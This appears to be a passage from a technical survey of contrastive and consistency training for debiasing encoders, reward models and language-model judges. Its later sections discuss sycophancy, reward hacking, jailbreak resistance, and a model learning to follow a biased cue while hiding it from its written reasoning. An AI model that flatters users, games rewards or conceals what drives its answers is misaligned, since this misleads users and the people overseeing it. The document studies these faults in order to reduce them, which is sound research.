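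A label can also depend on something that is present in the original and missing from its partner. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*, prove how much a minimal sufficient representation then loses. For views $v_1$ and $v_2$ and a task $T$, the minimal sufficient representation $z_1$ of the first view satisfies

$$I(v_1;T) = I(z_1;T) + I(v_1;T \mid v_2)$$

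The last term is the information about the task that is in the first view but not the second. A sufficient representation that is not minimal can keep some of this information, so it does at least as well on the task as a minimal one. Their example is a video paired with its soundtrack. The information the two share is enough to identify a person but not to track an object across the screen.

Suppose a dataset has ten equally common bird species in five pairs, and the two species in each pair share a shape and differ only in colour. Naming the species requires $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ nats. Randomly recoloured copies share only the shape, which provides $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ nats, so a minimal representation loses $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. The paper's upper limit on the error of the best possible classifier is then $1 - e^{-\ln 2} = 50\%$, which is exactly the error from guessing between two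 species of the same shape.

Training on Colored MNIST loses no label information if recolouring leaves the digit intact, because colour adds nothing once the shape is known. It does lose some if the copies are smudged or if the supposed bias feature carries real information about the label. The theorem describes the worst case. Almudévar and colleagues measured leftover private information and found that encoders trained with InfoNCE are often far from minimal, so they may lose less than in the worst case.

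To keep more information, Wang and colleagues add a term that rewards mutual information between each representation and its own input. One version reconstructs the input from the representation. The other avoids reconstruction by adding noise to the representation and using an InfoNCE estimate. Both versions improved SimCLR and two methods without negatives on several tasks. In debiasing, both versions would also preserve the bias, like the reconstruction task in the previous section.

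### How much should two views share?

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, propose a rule they call the InfoMin principle: good views share as little information as possible while each still contains everything about the label. For a label $y$ and an input $x$, the best views solve

$$\min_{v_1,v_2} I(v_1;v_2) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(v_1;y) = I(v_2;y) = I(x;y)$$

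The encoder loses signal if the views share less information than the task needs, and if they share more, it keeps irrelevant details and may generalise worse. Accuracy should therefore rise and then fall as the shared information shrinks. Tian and colleagues observed this when they used two patches of the same photograph as views and moved them apart. Accuracy peaked at an offset of 128 pixels.

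One experiment tested how the usefulness of the learned features depends on the task, using videos of a digit moving across a photograph. One view was a sequence of frames, and the other was a single later frame, altered to share only chosen factors with the video. A separate linear layer was then trained on the encoder's output for each of three tasks.

| What the views share | Error naming the digit | Error naming the background | Error locating the digit |
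|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8% | 88.6% | 13.6 pixels |
| Background | 88.6% | 51.7% | 16.1 pixels |
| Position | 57.9% | 87.6% | 3.95 pixels |
| Digit and position | 14.5% | 88.9% | 13.7 pixels |
| All three | 88.8% | 56.3% | 16.2 pixels |

Random guessing gives an error of 90%. When the views shared only the background, the error was 88.6%, so the encoder kept almost no information about the digit. When they shared only the position, the error was 57.9%, so the encoder kept some information about the digit even though the second view showed a randomly chosen digit. The last row shows the feature suppression described in the previous section, where the views share everything and the encoder learns the background at the expense of the digit.

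Tian and colleagues also trained a generator to produce such views. It transforms an image's colours, splits them into two views, and learns to reduce the information the views share. Without labels, it removed too much information and gave unstable results. When they added a classifier on each view to protect the label information, using 5,000 labelled images, accuracy on STL-10 reached 86.0%, compared with 81.5% for the unprocessed colour channels.

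This recipe would not be safe on biased data. In a Colored MNIST without bias-conflicting examples, colour determines the label, so two views that share only colour satisfy the constraint as well as two views that share only shape. Both pairs share 2.30 nats of information. To avoid this, the labels would have to come from data in which colour and digit are unrelated.

In *Feature Dropout*, Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues (2022) challenge the requirement that every view keep the label. They trained encoders on photographs with a shape, digits or letters drawn on top, and on recordings of spoken digits over background noise. Each dataset has two tasks, one for each component. A second network, the viewmaker, learned to alter each input within a fixed limit to make the contrastive task as hard as possible. It often made the added digit or shape unrecognisable by drawing over it, yet the encoder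 still learned both components.

| Data and task | Viewmaker views | Hand-designed views |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph with digits: object | 69.3% | 58.8% |
| Photograph with digits: digit | 94.3% | 86.7% |
| Photograph with letters: object | 71.9% | 74.8% |
| Photograph with letters: letter | 96.9% | 94.1% |
| Speech over noise: spoken digit | 60.8% | 53.6% |
| Speech over noise: type of noise | 97.0% | 43.3% |

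The hand-designed views for the recordings altered the sound wave. Another standard set, which hid parts of the spectrum, did worse on the spoken digit (10.1%) and scored 47.2% on the noise. On the photographs alone, hand-designed views did slightly better than the viewmaker (86.2% against 84.5%), so the viewmaker's advantage comes from data with two competing features.

Tamkin and colleagues call this effect feature dropout. Damaging the easy feature in some views counters feature suppression, because the encoder then needs the other features to match those views. They prove a version of this for a linear model in which each feature has its own correlation between the two views. If the easy feature is already partly learned, adding noise to it in one view makes the next training step learn the weaker features better. The result requires small weights and applies only to features that the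 model has not yet learned well.

For a digit drawn on a photograph, both accounts predict that altering the digit helps the encoder learn the photograph. Tian and colleagues' rule treats views that lose the digit as bad for a digit task, but Tamkin and colleagues found that the digit remained easy to read. Much of this difference is probably due to how often the views destroy the digit. Tian and colleagues replaced it at random in every pair, whereas Tamkin and colleagues' viewmaker left it legible in many views, so both views in a pair often still showed the same digit.

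Later theory fits this explanation. In the linear model of Van Assel and colleagues, the encoder can recover a disturbed signal if it still correlates more strongly across the views than the nuisance does. The augmentation overlap theory also allows some label changes, and its penalty for them is only an upper limit on the harm. The feature dropout experiments use four synthetic datasets, and neither theory establishes how much label damage is tolerable when training on real photographs.

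Damaging a bias only occasionally is not enough to remove it. With the viewmaker, digits could still be read with 94.3% accuracy, and a classifier could still use a colour bias that survived equally well. The viewmaker also alters whatever makes matching easy, which could be the signal. A targeted transformation should change the bias in nearly every pair and the signal as rarely as possible.

### A private part beside the shared one

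An encoder can store the features that the views share separately from those that differ, instead of choosing one set of features for every task. Xiao and colleagues' leave-one-out contrastive learning (LooC) does this with one projection head for each transformation and one more that is invariant to all of them. For example, the loss for the colour head uses two views with the same colour change as a positive pair and a differently coloured view of the same image as a negative. The shared encoder therefore has to keep colour, even though another head discards it.

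LooC raised the rotation score from 43.3% to 65.2%. A larger version that joins the outputs of all the heads reached 46.1% accuracy on a set of 1,010 species, compared with 36.2% for MoCo. Most of that gain came from more transformations and a larger network, because MoCo with the same transformations and several heads reached 43.4%, compared with 45.9% for LooC. *Leave-One-EquiVariant* (2024) applies the same idea to music. Rusak and colleagues describe a related method that applies the loss at several depths of the encoder so that different layers ignore different transformations.

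Joining the parts can bring a shortcut back. When Xiao and colleagues added the texture-sensitive part to the shared part, which ignores all transformations, accuracy rose from 78.5% to 80.3% on ordinary photographs but fell from 48.0% to 44.1% on damaged ones. They attribute this to the classifier's bias toward texture. In debiasing, the classifier for the biased task should therefore receive only the shared part.

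In *Stylistic-STORM (ST-STORM)*, Ouattara, Duthon and colleagues (2026) train two branches for photographs in which appearance can matter, such as those of roads in rain or snow. The content branch learns to give an image and its restyled copies similar representations, and the appearance branch learns to predict hidden parts of the image's appearance. On a weather recognition task, the appearance branch had an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 97%, compared with 90% for the content branch and 91% for MoCo-v3. The appearance branch kept more information about the weather, but the content branch kept enough that it would be a poor way to hide the weather from a classifier.

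Vo and colleagues use probes to measure this kind of leakage. Their method, FAnchor, attaches two small networks to each pretrained encoder, one for the shared part and one for the private part. A contrastive loss trains the shared part. FAnchor then tries to reconstruct the encoder's output from the shared part alone, and trains the private part to help with the reconstruction. Repeating what the shared part already contains would therefore help little.

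One experiment paired greyscale pictures of objects with captions that named the objects' shape, texture and colour, so that colour appeared only in the text. Linear classifiers could read shape and texture almost perfectly from the shared part of the representation once it had more than eight dimensions, and colour perfectly from the private part of the text representation. At 64 dimensions, they could also read texture from the private part with up to 46% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing and above 90% for the rival methods.

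On real video clips with sound, the separation was much harder. Every method that kept more information about sounds with no visible source also leaked more about what both sound and picture revealed. Vo and colleagues describe a clip labelled with the sound of wind, where moving leaves also reveal the wind.

These experiments separate images from text or sound. With an original image and its recoloured copy, the shared part should hold the digit and the private part the colour, but digit and colour are strongly correlated in biased data. A reconstruction target doesn't determine which part should hold information that both can supply, so colour could still enter the shared part.

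### Checks before and after training

The simplest check is to measure how often a transformed view keeps its label. People can label a random sample of views, or a classifier can do it if its training data had no link between bias and label. A classifier trained on biased data in which most 7s are green could misclassify a green 3 as a 7. If none of 300 randomly chosen views has changed its label, the true rate of label changes is below about 1% with 95% confidence.

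An average can hide the fact that a transformation damages some images much more than others. Tamkin and colleagues altered images 1,200 times and recorded the probability that a classifier gave to the correct class. For the viewmaker, the probabilities formed two clusters, one for views in which the added feature was still readable and one for views in which it was gone. If a transformation ruins a few images completely, those images need to be filtered out, but if it slightly damages every image, the editor itself needs to be improved.

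Probes show what training has done to the encoder. The check needs one probe for the signal and one for the bias, each trained on the encoder's features before and after contrastive training. Both should read the layer that the final classifier will use, and the test images should have no link between bias and label.

Parikh and colleagues' tests show two ways in which a single probe can mislead. Most standard methods for removing demographic information left much of it in place, so the researchers measured it with five probes of different kinds, all independent of the training. They also probed within each class. On the Dutch data, giving both groups the same overall distribution lowered the score for predicting the group from 0.77 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. But within a class, the score was 0.79, compared with 0.77 before.

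The two probes together suggest where to look for a fault:

| Signal probe after training | Bias probe after training | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same or better | Worse | The transformation works as intended |
| Worse | Worse | The transformation damages the signal, or the label depends on the supposed bias |
| Worse | Same or better | Both views still share the bias, and it suppresses the signal |
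| Same or better | Same or better | The transformation rarely changes the bias, or the projection head absorbs the change |

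## Paired views in text encoders, reward models and language-model judges

Text is easier to edit than images. A program can swap "he" for "she" without changing the rest of the sentence, whereas the image methods can leave smudged digits and badly cut-out birds. Some text methods use the altered version as a positive, as CDvG does. Others use it as a negative, or train a model to match a fixed target without any negatives.

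### Sentences with the gender swapped

BERT and similar text encoders pick up associations from their training text, such as a link between men and careers or between women and family. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *FairFil*, tried to remove such links by freezing BERT and training a filter, a small single-layer network, on top of its sentence embeddings.

The method replaces every gendered word in each training sentence with its counterpart from a fixed list, so "He is good at playing his basketball" becomes "She is good at playing her basketball". The filter turns the BERT embeddings of the original and altered sentences into $d$ and $d'$. These form a positive pair under InfoNCE, and the other sentences in a batch of 128 supply the negatives.

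Instead of cosine similarity, FairFil scores each pair with a small trained network. Such a flexible critic may leave gender in the embedding, so Cheng and colleagues added a second term that penalises information about the gendered word itself. For a batch of $N$ sentences, it is

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{CLUB}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\log q_\theta(w_i \mid d_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log q_\theta(w_j \mid d_i)\Big]$$

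Here $w_i$ is BERT's embedding of a gendered word in sentence $i$, and $q_\theta$ is another small network that learns to predict that word from $d_i$. If $d_i$ contains no information about the word, $q_\theta$ gives the right word about the same probability as words from other sentences, and the term is about zero. CLUB training lowers an upper bound on mutual information, whereas InfoNCE training raises a lower bound. The upper bound is reliable only when $q_\theta$ predicts well. The full loss is $-\mathcal{I}_{\text{NCE}} + \beta\,\mathcal{I}_{\text{CLUB}}$.

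Cheng and colleagues measured bias with the Sentence Encoder Association Test, which checks whether sentences about men lie closer than sentences about women to, say, sentences about careers. The effect size is zero when there is no difference. The table gives the average size of the effect over six such tests, for BERT as pretrained and after further training on two tasks: classifying the sentiment of film reviews and judging whether a passage answers a question. Sent-Debias, an earlier method, subtracts fixed "gender directions" from the embeddings.

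| Encoder | Bias, pretrained | Bias after sentiment training | Sentiment accuracy | Bias after question training | Question accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 0.354 | 0.291 | 92.7% | 0.365 | 91.3% |
| Sent-Debias | 0.256 | 0.212 | 89.1% | 0.321 | 90.6% |
| FairFil, contrastive term only | 0.179 | 0.191 | 91.7% | 0.266 | 91.0% |
| FairFil, both terms | 0.150 | 0.182 | 91.6% | 0.222 | 90.8% |

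On pretrained BERT, the contrastive term accounts for 0.175 of the 0.204 total reduction. Accuracy on the two tasks fell by about a point or less.

The averages look better than the individual tests. After sentiment training, four of the six effect sizes were larger with FairFil than without it, and one of them rose from 0.010 to 0.377. The average still fell, mostly because the effect size on one test, which measures how strongly names are associated with mathematics or the arts, dropped from 1.153 to 0.099.

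The method also assumes that bias enters a sentence only through the listed words. If a sentence mentions a nurse called Mary, both versions keep the name and the occupation, and the filter can still use them. The association test might not detect this, because it compares average similarities and doesn't measure whether a classifier could still predict gender from the embedding.

Pengyu Cheng, the first author of FairFil, later helped apply the second term to reward models, in a method that drops the positive pairs.

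### Biased answers as negatives

A reward model gives an answer to a question a single score for quality, and developers train chatbots on these scores. Language-model judges do a similar job, though some write a verdict on two answers instead of giving a score. Both can learn shortcuts from human preferences. If people often prefer detailed answers, which tend to be longer, a reward model can learn to score longer answers higher, and a chatbot trained on those scores may learn to pad its answers.

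Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench to measure twelve biases in language-model judges, including biases toward length, citations, attractive formatting, a confident tone and flattery. They began with pairs of answers that people had already ranked. For the stylistic biases, they created bias-conflicting examples by having a language model rewrite both answers, removing the bias feature from the better one and adding it to the worse one. A second model checked that the better answer was still better.

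Their main measure is the bias sensitivity rate, the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the change:

$$\text{BSR} = \frac{\text{verdicts correct before and wrong after}}{\text{verdicts correct before}}$$

The rate ranged from 10.2% to 42.4% across 18 existing judges. Ordinary accuracy predicted it poorly. Two reward models both judged about 83% of the unaltered pairs correctly, but their rates were 11.4% and 23.3%.

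To train more robust reward models, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to write additional bad answers that contain subtle errors and display one of the biases strongly. These answers serve as negatives in an InfoNCE loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s(x,r^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(x,r^+)/\tau} + e^{s(x,r^-)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{s(x,\tilde r_i^-)/\tau}}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $r^+$ the better answer, $r^-$ the ordinary worse answer and $\tilde r_i^-$ the biased bad answers. The function $s$ is the reward model's score for one answer, which replaces the similarity between two embeddings in NT-Xent. With no biased answers ($n=0$), the formula becomes the usual loss for training on preference pairs.

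Suppose the better answer scores 2, an ordinary worse answer scores 1, and a wrong answer with an impressive citation also scores 2. At the temperature of 0.5 that Zhou and colleagues used, the softmax gives the better answer a probability of 47%, and the loss is 0.76. The loss pushes down the cited answer's score about seven times as hard as the ordinary worse answer's. If the cited answer's score falls to 0, the loss drops to 0.14.

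The model therefore learns that a wrong answer with a citation should score below a right answer. The loss never compares an answer with a copy that differs only in the citation, so the model is not trained to give both the same score. In the GPT-4o answers, only the losing answer in each pair has the bias feature, so the model can lower its loss by treating a citation as evidence against an answer, which is a bias in the opposite direction.

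The results suggest this happened to some extent. The table shows four versions of a reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model. The hinge loss compares two answers at a time and requires a fixed gap between their scores. RewardBench, JudgeBench and RM-Bench are general tests of agreement with known preferences.

| Training | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, biased pairs | BSR | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
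|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss | 77.0% | 56.9% | 33.3% | 89.9% | 60.9% | 69.8% |
| Hinge loss with biased answers | 75.9% | 77.7% | 14.4% | 88.9% | 63.1% | 71.2% |
| InfoNCE | 74.3% | 58.4% | 30.4% | 87.4% | 62.3% | 67.5% |
| InfoNCE with biased answers | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% | 90.6% | 58.3% | 71.3% |

The last model is 5 points more accurate on the biased pairs than on the original ones. A judge that ignored the bias features should do about equally well on both, but all 18 existing judges did worse on the biased pairs. The bias sensitivity rate can't reveal this overcorrection, because for most of the biases the benchmark always puts the feature on the worse answer. A test that added citations to the better answer would reveal it.

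Most of the improvement came from adding the biased answers, which lowered the sensitivity rate by 18 or 19 points with either loss. Switching from the hinge loss to InfoNCE lowered it by 2 or 3 points. In CDvG, the translated images also helped more than the contrastive loss.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that general judging ability is largely intact, and most of the benchmark results support this. The exception is JudgeBench, where the score fell by 2.6 points compared with the plain hinge loss, and by 4 points (from 60.6% to 56.6%) when they repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's sensitivity rate fell from 31.2% to 9.3%. Using four biased answers for every ordinary bad one reduced Qwen's rate slightly further, to 11.3%, but lowered the score on every general benchmark.

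The training and the test cover the same list of biases, so these results don't show whether the model would resist an unlisted bias. The training data also contains some errors. GPT-4o discarded 11.9% of the answers it had written because the supposedly bad answer was better. In one discarded example, a user said they wanted to argue, and the "bad" answer was a useful guide to debating. Two people then checked 100 of the remaining pairs and found that the order of quality was right in 96% and the intended bias was present in 87%.

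Applied to a reward model, CDvG's approach would instead pair an answer with a longer or more flattering version of the same answer, pull their representations together, and use answers of different quality as negatives. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor the study in the next subsection trained a reward model this way, so it remains open whether positive pairs would avoid the overcorrection.

### Penalising information about the bias

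Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, remove the pairs and keep FairFil's second term. Their method, DIR, gives each pair of answers a bias label $b$, for example whether the first answer is longer than the second. The aim is

$$\max\; I(\text{preference};\, x, y, \bar y) - \lambda\, I(\text{preference};\, b)$$

where $y$ and $\bar y$ are the two answers and "preference" is the model's prediction of which one is better. Maximising a lower bound on the first term is the same as ordinary training on preference pairs. For the second term, Li and colleagues use the data processing inequality. The prediction depends on $b$ only through the model's internal representation $H$ of the answers, so

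$$I(\text{preference};\, b) \le I(H;\, b) \le \mathcal{I}_{\text{CLUB}}(H;\, b)$$

Training alternates between a small classifier, which learns to predict $b$ from the difference between the representations of the two answers, and the reward model, which learns to make this prediction fail. Unlike the InfoNCE loss with biased negatives, this penalty discourages the reward model from favoring answers either for being longer or for being shorter.

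Formatting gave the clearest result. Li and colleagues added a small number of false preferences for bold text and lists to the training data. An ordinary reward model then preferred the bold version of an answer to an otherwise identical plain one 89.0% of the time, and the list version 92.5% of the time. With DIR, the figures were 51.2% and 52.0%, where 50% is ideal. Three of four reported RewardBench scores also rose, but the fourth fell from 98.3% to 93.0%.

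To test for flattery bias, "Yes, you are right." was added to 40% of the training examples, and in 70% of those it was in the preferred answer. On test pairs with the phrase added to the worse answer, the ordinary model chose the better answer 82.6% of the time, DIR 88.6%, and InfoRM 87.2%. InfoRM compresses the whole representation without targeting any particular bias.

The effect on length was smaller. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.533 to 0.468, which is still strong, though some of it may be legitimate because longer answers are sometimes better. A chatbot trained with the DIR model averaged 679 tokens per answer, against 754 for the baseline. Its average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 66.2%, against 62.8% for the baseline, but about three quarters of that gain came from TriviaQA, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 55.9%.

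Li and colleagues also penalised length and flattery together. Accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 67.3% with ordinary training to 68.4% with the length penalty alone and 70.0% with both penalties. But each bias shrank less than when it was penalised alone. Accuracy on the flattery test was 84.4% with both penalties and 88.6% with the flattery penalty alone.

### Removing one reward bias can strengthen another

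An image encoder that can no longer use colour may rely on texture instead. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in reward models. It is harder to detect there because a chatbot in training produces answers that were not in the reward model's tests.

They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a strong existing reward model and subtracted a length penalty of $\lambda$ points per 100 tokens from its score. They did four training runs at each of three values of $\lambda$.

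| Measure | No penalty ($\lambda = 0$) | Strongest penalty ($\lambda = 8$) |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Confidence the model expresses | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

The answers became shorter, as intended, but they also became more confident and more often wrong. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so someone who checked only length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the level of the original model, which suggests that the penalty caused the changes. A likely reason is that hedging takes words, and reward models tend to score unhedged answers higher.

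In the DIR experiments, by contrast, a length penalty raised TriviaQA accuracy on the same Llama-3.1 chatbot from 32.6% to 47.2%, although it lowered the average over the nine benchmarks. The penalty was 0.1 points per 100 tokens, while Lamparth and colleagues used 4 or 8. The reward models have different scales, so the penalties aren't directly comparable, but their strength may explain part of the difference in results.

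Lamparth and colleagues also prove that testing a reward model on a fixed set of answers can't determine how a bias correction will turn out after training. They construct four cases that differ only in the chatbot at the start of training. The reward model, the correction and the test answers are the same, so every possible score on those answers is identical. After training, the correction succeeds cleanly in one case, succeeds while another bias grows in the second, shifts the problem to another bias in the third, and overcorrects in the fourth. Knowing the true quality of every test answer wouldn't help, because the outcome depends on answers that the chatbot gives only after training.

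Evaluating the trained chatbot's answers separates the four cases if evaluators also measure the other biases. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and flattery, but this shows only that reliance has not moved to one of the tracked biases. They surveyed 30 published methods for reducing reward biases and found none that reported enough to establish success. Zhou and colleagues tested their judges on fixed pairs and did not train a chatbot against them, so they would not have detected a shift to an untracked bias.

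The same study shows how two biases can be linked. It examined 14,375 replies by eight chatbots to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. Rewarding short answers could therefore also reward agreement, although the length penalty did not measurably increase flattery in the training experiment.

### Matching a clean prompt and a biased prompt

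Consistency training applies paired views to the chatbot itself. One view is a plain question, and the other is the same question with a cue that should not affect the answer, such as a remark that the user leans towards answer B. The training teaches the model to respond to the second prompt as it would to the first, and it uses no negative examples.

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, match the text of the response. The model first answers the clean prompt $x_0$. Training then makes the same response $y$ more likely after each prompt $x$ that contains a cue:

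$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} = -\sum_{x} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad y \sim \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_0)$$

Here $\pi_{\theta_0}$ is the model before training and $\pi_\theta$ the model in training. Training does not require knowing the right answer to the question. Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on one kind of cue and found that biased reasoning fell by 86% on new tasks with that cue. It also fell by 37% on average with kinds of cue not used in training.

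Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared this with matching the model's internal activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{activation}} = \sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{\ell,t}\,\big\lVert h_{\theta,\ell,t}(x) - h_{\theta_0,\ell,t}(x_0)\big\rVert^2$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and the average is over the tokens at the end that both prompts share. The two methods reduced sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts) by similar amounts. Matching outputs defended better against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Matching activations had almost no effect on how often the model refused harmless requests.

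Both losses constrain more than the answer. The clean prompt contains no cue, so the response to it never mentions one, and training the model to match that response also trains it not to mention the cue. The model could then still follow the cue without showing it in its written reasoning, which would make the bias harder to catch.

To avoid this, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, match only how often the model gives the answer that the cue suggests. They sample many responses to each prompt and set $T = 1$ for a response that follows the cue and $T = 0$ for one that doesn't. With $p_x$ as the share that follow the cue on the biased prompt and $p_{\text{ref}}$ as the share that happen to pick the same option on the clean prompt, each response to the biased prompt earns the reward

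$$r = -(p_x - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p_x)$$

Suppose 40% of responses pick the suggested option when the cue is present and 5% do so without it. A response that follows the cue then earns $-0.35 \times 0.6 = -0.21$, and one that does not follow it earns $+0.14$. When the two rates are equal, every reward is zero. The reward does not depend on the wording, so the model can write about the cue without penalty.

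Imran and colleagues trained two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B, on prompts containing an argument for a wrong answer. They then tested six kinds of cue on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test.

| Result | Output matching | Rate matching |
|---|---|---|
| Following the cue type used in training | Fell more | Fell less |
| Following other cues, Llama 3.1 8B | Fell | Fell by a similar amount |
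| Following other cues, GPT-OSS 20B | No significant change | Fell |
| Mentioning the cue in cases where it changed the answer (other cues) | Fell sharply in both models | No significant fall for any cue |

The last row supports the concern about hidden bias. When Imran and colleagues ran output matching with two copies of the clean prompt, the model mentioned cues about as often as before, so the drop came from the pairing and not from fine-tuning in general. Rate matching doesn't fully avoid the problem, since GPT-OSS mentioned the cue type used in training less often afterwards. It also requires many samples. Although it used only 64 questions, the model generated 128 responses to each of two prompts per question, or 16,384 in total.

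The models answered at most about a quarter of the test questions correctly, and each measurement compares one response with the cue to one without it. Some switches towards the suggested answer are therefore due to chance. Output matching also produced smaller reductions than Chua and colleagues found, perhaps because the test questions were much harder than the training questions.

### Why matching does not collapse

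Alignment without negatives risks collapse because training can change the representations of both views, and the easiest way to make them agree is to give every input the same representation. Output and activation matching avoid this by training toward fixed targets. These targets come from a frozen copy of the original model and differ from question to question.

Suppose there are two questions, and the original model answers A to one and B to the other. A collapsed model that gives each answer half the time, whatever the question, has a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ per question. A model that ignores the cue and answers each question as the original did has a loss of zero. In activation matching, constant activations would also be far from targets that vary. The frozen copy keeps different inputs apart, as negatives do in InfoNCE.

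In rate matching, the target is the clean rate of the model being trained, so it can shift during training. A model that answered every question with nonsense would never pick the suggested option, with or without the cue, so its two rates would match. Two other parts of the method prevent this. A penalty keeps the model close to a fixed reference model, and only responses to the biased prompt earn a reward, so training has no direct incentive to change the model's responses to the clean prompt. Imran and colleagues also describe an optional term that ties the clean rate to its starting value, but they didn't need it in their experiments.

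In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) put all three methods into one framework and give the same advice in general form. To rule out trivial solutions, they recommend combining the consistency term with an ordinary training objective or with a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

### When consistency reinforces a fault

A frozen target prevents collapse but also preserves the original model's behavior on the clean prompt. If the model gives a wrong answer without the cue, training teaches it to give the same wrong answer with the cue.

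Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested how consistency training affects models that already have a fault. They fine-tuned seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to show one of four faults, which produced 108 test models. They then applied seven kinds of consistency training, including output matching and activation matching. In the other five, the model generates its own training examples, for instance by writing several answers and keeping the one it is most confident in.

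The outcome depended on the fault:

- **Reward hacking**, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem, usually became less common. The two best methods reduced it in 80% of runs.
- **Emergent misalignment**, broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of harmful examples, also usually declined, in 74–76% of runs with the two best methods.
- **Reliance on a spurious correlation** in restaurant reviews, the fault closest to a coloured digit, hardly changed in either direction.
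- **Sycophancy** usually got worse. Depending on the method, it declined in only 12% to 42% of runs.

The figures count how many runs improved, so a tiny improvement counts as much as a large one. The sycophancy result doesn't directly contradict Chua and colleagues, because they began with an ordinary chatbot, while Africa and Mani began with models fine-tuned on examples in which the user proposes a correct answer to a sum and the model confirms it. After that fine-tuning, the models confirmed wrong answers too.

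Africa and Mani argue that training for consistency suppresses unstable faults and strengthens steady ones. A model that cheats only under some phrasings will often generate an honest answer to train on, but a model that nearly always agrees with the user will rarely generate a dissenting one.

For methods that pick the highest-scoring of several answers, they prove a more exact condition. A fault becomes more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to have it, and less common if they are less likely to. For example, if a model shows the fault in 30% of its answers and the method picks from three, the fault appears in $1 - 0.7^3 \approx 66\%$ of the chosen answers when faulty answers always score higher, and in $0.3^3 \approx 3\%$ when they always score lower.

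This suggests scoring a sample of answers before training to see whether the faulty ones score higher. This quick check covers only part of the risk, because in Africa and Mani's experiments, much of the decline in the unstable faults came from fine-tuning a model on its own output without any selection.
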